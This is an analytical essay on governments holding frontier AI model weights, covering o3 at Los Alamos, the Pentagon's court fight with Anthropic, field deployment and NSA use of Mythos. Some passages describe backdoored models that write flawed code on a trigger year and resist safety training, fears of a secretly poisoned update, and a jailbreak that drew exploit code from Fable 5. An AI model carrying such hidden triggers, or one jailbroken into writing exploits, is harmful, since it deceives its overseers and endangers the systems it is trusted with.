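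Retraining a model on weapons data, like fine-tuning one on secret test examples, is a stronger reason for the government to hold the weights than asking the model questions is. But cleared OpenAI staff or the laboratory's contractor could do the retraining with OpenAI's permission. If OpenAI refused, the NNSA could ask another developer. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* lists Anthropic, Google and xAI alongside OpenAI, though a general collaboration agreement doesn't oblige any of them to supply weights.

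Retraining could also expose secrets within the laboratories. Asking a model questions doesn't change its weights, so one scientist's documents don't become part of the model the next scientist uses. But a model retrained on one programme's secrets might repeat them to someone cleared only for another programme. The NNSA might then need separate versions for different groups of users, which would mean more files to guard even if Los Alamos remained the only government holder.

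If the laboratory used the model in a way OpenAI had rejected, the company could withhold newer models and technical help or go to court, but it couldn't switch off a copy on a closed network. The scientists are therefore less likely to lose the model suddenly, but they depend on OpenAI for anything newer than o3.

### What a frozen copy loses

o3 can still do everything it could do when it arrived, but it was no longer OpenAI's latest model when the laboratory announced the launch. OpenAI had released o3 to the public in April 2025 and GPT-5 on 7 August, three weeks before the announcement. Physicists elsewhere soon adopted GPT-5. *Agentic Exploration of Physics Models* (2025) used it as the state of the art in its main experiments, while three open models struggled with even the simplest tasks. This doesn't show how far o3 trails GPT-5, but it suggests that a weaker model may fail at a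 physics problem instead of just taking longer.

By June 2026 OpenAI's newest model was GPT-5.6, according to Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026). Vox's April 2026 report names only o3 on Venado, and neither OpenAI nor the NNSA appears to have named a newer model there. In December 2025 OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) referred only to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado and left further projects to later agreements. Newer weights may have arrived without an announcement.

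A frozen copy's knowledge also goes out of date. The training data for o3 runs to about June 2024, and on a closed network the model can't search the web for later research, so someone has to bring in new papers. The copy also lacks any corrections OpenAI makes to later versions, such as defences against newly discovered ways round a model's safeguards. Lacking those defences probably matters less on Venado than in a public service, because Venado's users are cleared employees.

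Keeping a model unchanged lets scientists repeat an analysis with it two years later. The laboratory could keep an old version for this purpose and use a newer one for everyday work.

The everyday model's lag depends on how often the laboratory replaces it. OpenAI released o3 publicly a little more than four months before the launch announcement. If the laboratory could cut that delay to three months, always chose a newly released model and replaced it once a year, the version in use would be between three and fifteen months old, or nine months on average. Replacing it every three months would cut the average to four and a half months but would require four deliveries and four security reviews a year.

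New hardware arrives much more slowly. Supercomputers at Los Alamos last about three to five years, according to Vox. Vox expected two new ones, Mission and Vision, to arrive in summer 2026, but NNSA (2026) now expects full deployment in 2027 and 2028. Before then, the laboratory can run a newer model on Venado if OpenAI supplies one that suits its chips.

Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, argued in June 2026 that AI must keep pace with industry as cloud services do, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* (2026). This favours having a contractor regularly supply new models over keeping one delivery for years. But even in a classified cloud, someone has to bring each new model across the barrier and get it approved.

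### The security trade

Los Alamos's copy of o3 is probably harder to steal than OpenAI's own. The laboratory has armed guards, staff with security clearances and computers with no connection to the wider internet. Its defences exist to protect nuclear-weapon designs, which many foreign spies would want more than o3. Even so, the extra copy gives thieves another target.

Running the model on Venado also exposes the weights to a new group of insiders. The laboratory has about 18,000 employees, though few can have administrator access to the machine. Scientists who can only query the model would find it very hard to extract the weights. The people who maintain the machine, its storage and any backups could be a greater risk, depending on how OpenAI and the laboratory protect the weights.

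An air gap doesn't stop someone from carrying a drive out of the building, and insiders have taken secrets out of Los Alamos before. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who worked there during the Second World War, gave atomic-bomb designs to the Soviet Union. In 2006, police answering a call at a trailer in the town found classified documents and flash drives that a contract worker had taken home.

Thieves have less reason to want o3 as it ages. Replacing it with OpenAI's latest model would make Venado more useful to the scientists, but it would also make the weights stored there more valuable to thieves.

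## Claude on Pentagon networks: military use and a developer that refused terms

In 2026 the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic might disable or alter its Claude models during a military operation. Anthropic had just refused to let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The court record shows that Anthropic couldn't access the copies the Pentagon was running, much as OpenAI couldn't switch off its model at Los Alamos. Anthropic could still shape or withhold the next version of Claude, and it could have done so even if the Pentagon had held the weights.

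### A fixed model on a cloud company's machines

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national-security customers, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Judge Rita Lin wrote the order in one of the two lawsuits that followed. Military users reach Claude Gov through other companies' platforms. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* reports that Amazon Web Services is the cloud host and that the military used Claude to analyse data, write memos and help draft battle plans.

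Most of the technical detail comes from sworn declarations by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, and the government offered no evidence against them. Anthropic delivers a finished model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors. The model's weights then stay the same however people use it, and Anthropic can't see what users type. To change the model's behaviour, Anthropic has to train a replacement. The cloud companies and the Pentagon test each replacement on prompts that resemble real tasks, and it goes into use only if they approve it.

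Claude Gov also has fewer safeguards than the public version, which includes software that can intervene when it detects harmful use. Claude Gov's software only gives each prompt a risk score. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores.

The remaining limit was Anthropic's usage policy. By January 2026 the version for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations, some intelligence collection and the analysis of foreign intelligence. It had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Lin found that the policy was purely contractual, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and couldn't directly see how the military used the model. The Pentagon could therefore have tried Claude on either prohibited task without Anthropic knowing.

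This was a contractor-held classified copy. Amazon already sells access to Claude to ordinary customers, so if Amazon was the only host, the arrangement put the weights in another data centre without giving them to another company. If the Pentagon had held its own copy, one more organisation would have had the weights.

### Three powers a supplier might have

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. He set out the government's fears in a memo dated 2 March 2026, warning that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation.

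Ramasamy replied three days later that Anthropic "does not maintain any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and that its staff could not log into a military system to modify or disable a model. He added that any update needed approval from both the government and its cloud provider.

In his next declaration, on 24 March, Michael dropped the claim about shutting Claude off and discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers later told Lin that the Department of War (DoW, the Pentagon's current name) was worried that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had secretly "poisoned", and that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern".

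| Power | Did Anthropic have it? | Would government custody remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or changing the running copy | No, though the cloud company could stop it | Yes, and the cloud company's power too |
| Building behaviour into a model before delivery | Yes, subject to the Pentagon's tests | No, though the government could examine and retrain the model |
| Withholding the next version | Yes | No |

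Custody deals best with the power to stop a running copy. On the Pentagon's networks, only the cloud company and the government had that power. In March the Pentagon told the court that it was working with cloud providers to make sure Anthropic's leaders couldn't change the existing systems on their own. Custody would also have removed the cloud company's power, but the dispute wasn't about the cloud company.

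A more serious concern is that a developer could build behaviour into a model beforehand. Some built-in behaviour is open and well meant. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A developer could also hide behaviour on purpose. In a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with planted flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Later standard safety training did not remove the behaviour.

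Ordinary testing could easily miss a trigger like that. If a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in a million, 100,000 random test prompts have less than a 10% chance of revealing it, and testers would need about three million for a 95% chance. They can improve the odds by trying likely triggers, such as the names of weapons or places, but they can't try every possible trigger.

Holding the weights would help somewhat, because the government could study the model's activations and retrain it. But the teams that found a hidden goal in Anthropic's 2025 exercise had the training data as well as the weights. Government testers could also do the same work on the cloud company's machines, if the contract allowed it.

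Judge Lin of the Northern District of California did not rule out a poisoned update, but said the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned one and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The Pentagon had been auditing its Anthropic software for malicious changes and did not claim to have found any. It also decided when to deploy a new version, so it could refuse one it distrusted.

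If the military refuses an update, its model becomes outdated, and holding the weights doesn't prevent that either. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), which covers the appeal hearing in May, quotes a remark that AI three months later would be "totally different". To keep up, the Pentagon would need either Anthropic's cooperation or another developer.

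### From "any lawful use" to a ban

Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon went well until late 2025. Anthropic had received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance.

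On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract the department uses to buy AI services. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, explained the company's position in an email to Michael. He argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could do, and that AI made possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

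Two incidents made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael recalled that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders said the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to a restriction. This offered some flexibility, but to a commander in the middle of an operation, having to call for permission would look much like a veto. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's role in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports cited in the case described Anthropic raising concerns with the software company Palantir about the 3 January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection to that use.

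Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred every company that does business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including activity unrelated to defence.

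On 3 March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The company received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to agreeing a contract. Anthropic proposed wording under which its licence gave it no right to "control or veto" the Pentagon's lawful operational decisions, but the talks failed. On 5 March (6 March in Bot Mutiny's account), the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by about the start of September.

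A department that expected sabotage at any moment would be unlikely to leave the software running for six months. But contractors had built Claude into other products, and replacing it safely would take time even if the fear was genuine.

### Two laws, two rulings

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because the Pentagon had designated it a supply chain risk under two laws, and only the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit can review designations under one of them. The courts reached opposite results, mainly because the laws define a supply chain risk differently.

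Lin's case concerned 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a procurement law from a 2010 effort to protect military systems from tampering. It covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" it. Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She read the law as aimed at covert acts, while Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly during a contract negotiation. Nothing in the record explained why a company that asked questions and refused a term would then sabotage its models.

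She also found that the Pentagon had not followed the law's procedures. Before using the law, the secretary must determine that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Hegseth asserted this without discussing any such measures, although the Pentagon could have stopped buying Claude. The Pentagon's regulations also call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it himself while negotiating with the company.

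Lin also concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth by denying the company a chance to respond beforehand. Officials' own behaviour counted heavily against them. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance", but had also considered using a law that would have treated it as essential to national security. The government later discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model. Lin rejected a separate claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

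The other case concerned a designation under 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. On 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

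The final decision came on 25 September, in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. As Bot Mutiny quotes the opinion, the majority read the 2018 law to cover the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Anthropic shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version. Because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", the majority held that this could qualify even if the company's intentions were noble.

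That reasoning made the lack of a kill switch much less important. The majority accepted that the Pentagon would need new versions, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". It allowed Hegseth to break completely with Anthropic instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude. It also held that any failure to give advance notice was harmless, since the company had responded to a later notice and lost on 3 June. On free speech, it found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI regulation.

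Henderson read "manipulate" alongside the verbs around it, such as "sabotage", and concluded that it required intentional deception and subversion. She did not believe Congress had meant the law to reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also warned that the company replacing Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. Frazier (2026) similarly objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words describe different threats.

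Henderson's warning is hard to dismiss because every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests. The majority's definition could therefore cover every developer, and the secretary would choose which ones to exclude.

The rulings are compatible because the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with how Lin applied the narrower law. The 2018 designation still keeps Claude out of the Pentagon's supply chain. Lin's decision covers the other designation, as well as the president's order to civilian agencies and the ban on contractors' private business with Anthropic. Even so, the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using Mythos in April.

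Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in November, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear it because that court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The government had appealed Lin's temporary order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

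### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument is that armed forces need to know in advance what they may do with a tool, because they train people, write procedures and build other software around it. Anthropic had two restrictions in February 2026, but it could have added more later. Sharon Swingle, the government's lawyer, told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), who had supported the government in the D.C. case, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

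Even two restrictions can be difficult to apply. Warships already have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person might react too slowly. If the navy wanted Claude to help such a system tell missiles from decoys, its lawyers might say this wasn't lethal autonomous warfare while Anthropic's might say it was, and the ship's captain couldn't wait for them to agree. The Pentagon can also fairly argue that Congress and an elected president should decide what the military may do, since voters can't remove a company's executives.

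Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) opens by stating that the company isn't trying to force the Pentagon to do business with it. Anthropic objects to the Pentagon using a law against sabotage to respond to a disagreement over terms. Anthropic's usage restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised Claude and granted the company clearances. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

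Anthropic also knows more than its customer about how Claude fails. Its warning that the model isn't ready to select targets alone is partly technical advice, and the military is safer if suppliers feel able to give such advice. A company that has seen a competitor banned after such a warning has a reason to keep quiet about its own product's faults.

The two arguments are largely compatible. The Pentagon had a good reason not to build critical systems on a product whose terms it could not accept, but it had much weaker grounds for treating Anthropic as a likely saboteur, especially after it dropped the claim that the company could interfere with a running model.

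### What custody would have changed

The Pentagon could have kept using Claude Gov after the deadline, because Anthropic had no way to shut the model off. Holding the weights on its own machines in February 2026, with the staff and software to run them, would have given the Pentagon an ability it already had. Claude was due to leave the Pentagon's networks because the Pentagon ordered its removal.

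Holding the weights would not have given the Pentagon permission for the two prohibited uses either. A licence binds the customer wherever the weights are stored. If the Pentagon had wanted to buy the weights, Anthropic would presumably have asked for the same two restrictions, and the negotiation would have failed at the same point.

Anthropic's restrictions might have been harder to enforce if the government had held the weights. A company that sues the US government for breaking a contract can usually win money but not an order to stop. Under the actual arrangement, the Pentagon's platform partners had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy, and the cloud company had the technical ability to refuse a prohibited use. Nobody outside the government would have had that ability if the government had held the weights. That would help a government that intends to use a model against its developer's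 terms, but Anthropic could have responded by withholding the next version, and other developers would have had a reason not to hand over their weights.

A copy of a model's weights includes any refusals the developer trained into the model. If a future Claude refused to choose targets without a person's approval, the Pentagon would have to retrain its copy to remove the refusal. A little fine-tuning might be enough, but the Pentagon would still need chips, engineers who know how to do it, and a licence that allows changes to the model.

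The Pentagon would also have to check what else the retraining had changed. A model that no longer refuses to choose targets may have become less likely to point out that its information is incomplete. It would have to repeat the testing for every new version. If a new version arrived every three months, and retraining and testing took six weeks, each version would be nearly halfway to being replaced before the Pentagon could use it.

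Removing a refusal doesn't make a model good at the task it refused. Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was that Claude would make mistakes. A model that identifies 99% of targets correctly gets 100 wrong in every 10,000, whoever holds the weights. Training the model on the military's combat data might reduce the errors, but a cleared contractor could do that work if the developer agreed.

Remedies short of holding the weights would have met most of the Pentagon's stated fears. The Pentagon could have kept the last approved version available, so that it still had a working model if an update was faulty or withheld. The contract could have guaranteed use of each delivered version for, say, two years, ruled out case-by-case approval, and let government testers examine new versions on the cloud company's machines. A second supplier would have offered some protection if Anthropic stopped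 delivering. A copy of the weights would not have changed Anthropic's terms, so the Pentagon needed different terms or a different developer for the two prohibited uses.

### Forces with no connection

A submarine that must stay silent can't use a classified data centre on land, and neither can a unit when an enemy is jamming its radio links. Both need a model on their own hardware. Which models they can run depends mostly on how much memory and electricity they have.

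A model with one trillion weights, stored at half a byte each, needs at least seven Nvidia H100 chips. A standard server with eight of them weighs about 130 kilograms and draws up to 10 kilowatts. A large ship or a field headquarters with a good generator could run one. Google has offered its Gemini models since 2025 on servers that customers can keep on their premises without an outside connection, so a frontier model can run in isolation where there is room for the hardware.

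Smaller equipment needs smaller models. Nvidia's Jetson AGX Thor, a computer for robots, has 128 gigabytes of memory and uses at most about 130 watts. It could hold OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model with 117 billion weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b needs only 16 gigabytes, which many laptops have. Small drones that must find a target despite jamming generally use compact image-recognition models instead of language models.

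The American company EdgeRunner AI retrained gpt-oss-20b on military documents in 2025 for use on disconnected devices. It reported that the retrained model matched or beat GPT-5 on most of its military tests, which the company wrote itself and which covered subjects such as combat medicine and cyber operations. Answering questions about military subjects is easier than planning an operation, but the result suggests that a small model can be good enough for looking up a procedure or summarising a manual.

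Closed frontier models do not appear to be installed on field equipment. The Claude deployment described in the court record ran through cloud providers. OpenAI said its 2026 agreement with the Pentagon was limited to the cloud, and it ruled out putting its models on edge devices (computers in the field), where autonomous weapons might use them. The concern is reasonable, because a weapon that has lost its connection can't receive a person's approval.

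If a ship did need a frontier model, it would need a local copy, but a run-only copy, which the crew could use but not alter, would be enough. The copy would also have to keep working without contacting the developer. Some commercial software stops if it can't reach a licence server, which would amount to a kill switch on an eleven-week submarine patrol. The developer could solve this by issuing a key that lasts longer than the patrol.

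Spreading copies across a fleet would greatly increase the risk of theft. If 50 ships and field sites each had a 1% yearly chance of losing the weights, the chance of at least one loss in a year would be about 39%. An enemy is much more likely to capture equipment in the field than a data centre in Virginia. Encryption and automatic erasure would lower the risk, but an enemy who captured a machine would have unlimited time to attack its protections. With open models, the enemy would gain little from the weights unless the military had trained secrets into them.

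## The National Security Agency and Mythos: a chip shortage and a sudden loss of access

In spring 2026, while the Pentagon was removing Claude from its networks, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using a more powerful Anthropic model called Mythos. In May, US intelligence agencies reportedly lacked the chips to run some of the newest models on classified networks, and a copy of the weights would not have solved that problem. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the latest version of Mythos because of a Commerce Department order, and a local copy of the weights might have prevented this.

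### Project Glasswing and the NSA's uses of Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 but considered it too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. It offered the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to help defenders repair important software. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* reports that about 40 organisations had access at first, and that the NSA was one of those Anthropic had not named. By early June, about 200 firms had access (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*).

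The NSA used Mythos for increasingly sensitive work. The agency first tried the model on its own systems and then looked for flaws in Microsoft's, according to *Anthropic’s Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026). By June it was exploring offensive operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the agency to help it use and customise the model, according to *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (Ferreira, 2026). *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it* (2026), an August New York Times article in The Philadelphia Inquirer, adds that the NSA was looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. A former senior official said that stopping would have been "unilateral disarmament".

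A US official told the Associated Press that Mythos had identified certain flaws in classified government systems within hours during an authorised exercise, but that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The evidence does not support the stronger claim Senator Mark Warner made at a hearing on 11 June, that the model had broken into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours.

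### Why weights are useless without chips

On 23 May the New York Times reported that the CIA, the NSA and other agencies could not test or use the newest versions of ChatGPT on their classified networks because those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell superchip. The agencies mostly run their classified models in isolated data centres that Amazon Web Services operates for them, and these had too few of the chips (the article appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*).

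The chip shortage would have stopped the agencies even if OpenAI had given them the weights. An agency needs 13 of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips just to load a trillion-weight model at one byte per weight.

Those 13 chips have only 40 gigabytes left over, which may be too little for even one demanding user. A model stores intermediate results for every token it processes. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights, whose design is public, stores about half a megabyte per token in a common format, so a file of 100,000 tokens (a few hundred pages) needs about 52 gigabytes. If the larger model needed the same amount, two standard eight-chip servers would have room for five such files at once. Handling a thousand at once would take about 650 more chips, even if they could all share one loaded copy of the weights. Most requests are shorter and developers have ways to save memory, but an agency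 with thousands of analysts would still need many more than 13 chips.

If the agency had too few chips, it could leave the weights on ordinary drives and read them in as needed, but the model would be extremely slow. If the model has a terabyte of weights and uses all of them for every token, drives that deliver ten gigabytes a second would take 100 seconds per token. A 500-token answer would take almost 14 hours.

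Officials did not explain why the new ChatGPT models needed Grace Blackwell in particular. One likely reason is that Nvidia sells racks in which 72 Blackwell chips exchange data at high speed, while a standard H100 server links only eight this way. Software designed for the larger group may run badly on the smaller one. The racks also need liquid cooling and far more electricity than older equipment, so a cloud company can't simply put them in an existing classified data centre.

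Mythos works better on the new chips but can run on the previous generation. To work around the shortage, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles authorised the NSA to keep using an advanced Anthropic model despite the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Anthropic and the government were also finalising a classified contract for the NSA. The contract left out the "any lawful use" wording the Pentagon had insisted on and barred using the model on Americans' data. The intelligence agencies were comfortable with that limit because the law already restricts how they collect information on Americans.

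The White House approved a secret request for $9 billion, partly to build facilities for the superchips. In May, Congress still had to approve the money, and the administration was moving $800 million from other programmes to get computing capacity sooner. The Philadelphia Inquirer warns that Amazon and other providers would need considerable time to build the data centres even if the money came immediately. Amazon had announced a $50 billion upgrade of its government cloud the year before.

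Holding the weights would not have shortened the government's wait, because a government-owned data centre needs the same chips, electricity and cooling. OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't cover the NSA. A new contract that included the weights would have fixed that, but the NSA would still have had nowhere to run them. The agencies could do some work on unclassified networks, where commercial data centres had the new chips, but former intelligence officials warned that this could expose secrets.

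### The order of 12 June and its reversal

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners could use it.

At 1:15 p.m. on 12 June, officials telephoned Anthropic and gave it 90 minutes to withdraw both versions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026). A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick followed at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before distributing the models anywhere in the world or sharing them with people who were not US citizens, and it threatened criminal and civil penalties. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this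 the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

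Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. Officials had told the company about a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the problem. A person briefed on the conversations disputed this.

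Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic was defending its own product, but several officials also told the New York Times that an Amazon document explaining the concerns was misleading. The jailbreak was also a weak reason to cut off Mythos 5, whose users were vetted organisations. Anthropic had deliberately given them a version with fewer safeguards, so they had much less need for a jailbreak.

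Access returned in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, including government agencies, but whether the NSA was among them is not public. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them proactively. The company had also trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, and by August the NSA was using versions of Mythos.

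### Which access was remote

Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reports that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5, but that the agency may have kept earlier versions under prior arrangements. An official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said the NSA's red teams, which test its own networks by attacking them, had lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Project Glasswing.

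The access the NSA lost was probably remote. Anthropic can cut off every remote user by disabling a service on its own machines, but it couldn't reach the Pentagon's classified copies of Claude. The NSA could instead have had a local copy and told its analysts to stop using it once their authority lapsed, but the dates make this less likely. The order arrived on 12 June, three days after Mythos 5 was released. In August, a Pentagon official boasted of integrating a Gemini model within four days of its commercial release. At that speed, the NSA would have had a local copy of Mythos 5 on 13 June, a day after the order, unless Anthropic had delivered one before the release.

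Some version of an Anthropic model probably ran on the NSA's classified networks. Officials presented the agency's continued use of Anthropic as a way around the chip shortage there, which makes little sense if the model ran only on commercial machines. The tests of classified systems suggest the same, since a remote model can't explore a network that has no outside connection. But testers could have taken software from the network and examined it elsewhere, and officials have not explained how the tests were done.

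The earlier versions that remained available were not necessarily running locally. Anthropic said the order didn't affect its other models, so the NSA could have continued to use Mythos Preview remotely.

### Whether a local copy would have kept working

A copy of Mythos on a classified network would have kept running on 12 June if it didn't need to contact Anthropic for permission and the NSA had enough of the older chips. But the copy would probably have been an earlier version, which the agency may have kept anyway.

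The order probably could not have applied to a copy the NSA already held. Harvard Law Review identifies it as an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Lawfare explains that such a letter takes effect immediately, and that the export rules treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. The letter also covered "in-country transfers", but under the export rules that term means a change of user or use within a foreign country.

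An American analyst who uses a copy already in Maryland does none of these things. The NSA employs only US citizens, and Lutnick addressed the letter to Anthropic. The order could have mattered if the agency had wanted a foreign engineer at Anthropic to help with the copy or an allied officer to use it. Moving the copy to an overseas base would also be an export, although the ordinary rules include an exception for official use by US agencies.

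Lawyers also questioned whether the order was valid for remote services. Harvard Law Review asks whether a provider "exported" anything by letting people use a model on its machines, and finds it odd that Commerce cited a rule about foreign military intelligence. A court might have agreed with Anthropic, but probably not in time to help the NSA, because the company complied within hours and the dispute ended in 18 days.

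The NSA would have been slightly more likely to lose access because of the order if its copy were in Amazon's classified data centre than if it were on the NSA's own machines. The letter didn't bind Amazon, but Amazon might have suspended the model as a precaution while its lawyers studied the rules, and Commerce could have sent Amazon a letter of its own. If the NSA ran the machines, no company would have to decide whether to suspend the model. A contract could provide much the same protection by requiring Amazon to keep the model running for cleared American users unless it received an order that expressly covered them.

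A copy of the weights couldn't protect the NSA from a deliberate decision by its own government. In February President Trump told every agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon began removing models that Anthropic couldn't switch off. Trump could likewise order the NSA to delete its copy.

The loss of access in June looks more like an accident. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that NSA officials took no part in the decision. The order also concerned foreigners, while the agency's staff are Americans. A local copy would protect the NSA from such accidents, but the Commerce Department could also have prevented this one by calling the agency before it sent the letter.

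### Whether an exemption would have been enough

The order never prohibited NSA analysts from using Mythos 5, so an exemption for the agency would have needed to give Anthropic a lawful way to keep the service running for them. Anthropic would have had to separate approved accounts from all the others and make sure that no barred employee worked on the system. Separating the accounts seems feasible, because Glasswing was by invitation and Anthropic knew which organisations had access. Keeping barred employees off the system would have been hard to arrange in 90 minutes at a company with many foreign researchers.

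Lutnick's letter of 26 June dealt with both problems. It exempted the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). If the first letter had included the same wording, approved agencies could have kept Mythos 5 while the government still stopped the public from using Fable 5. An exemption would therefore have prevented this particular loss of access without putting the weights anywhere new.

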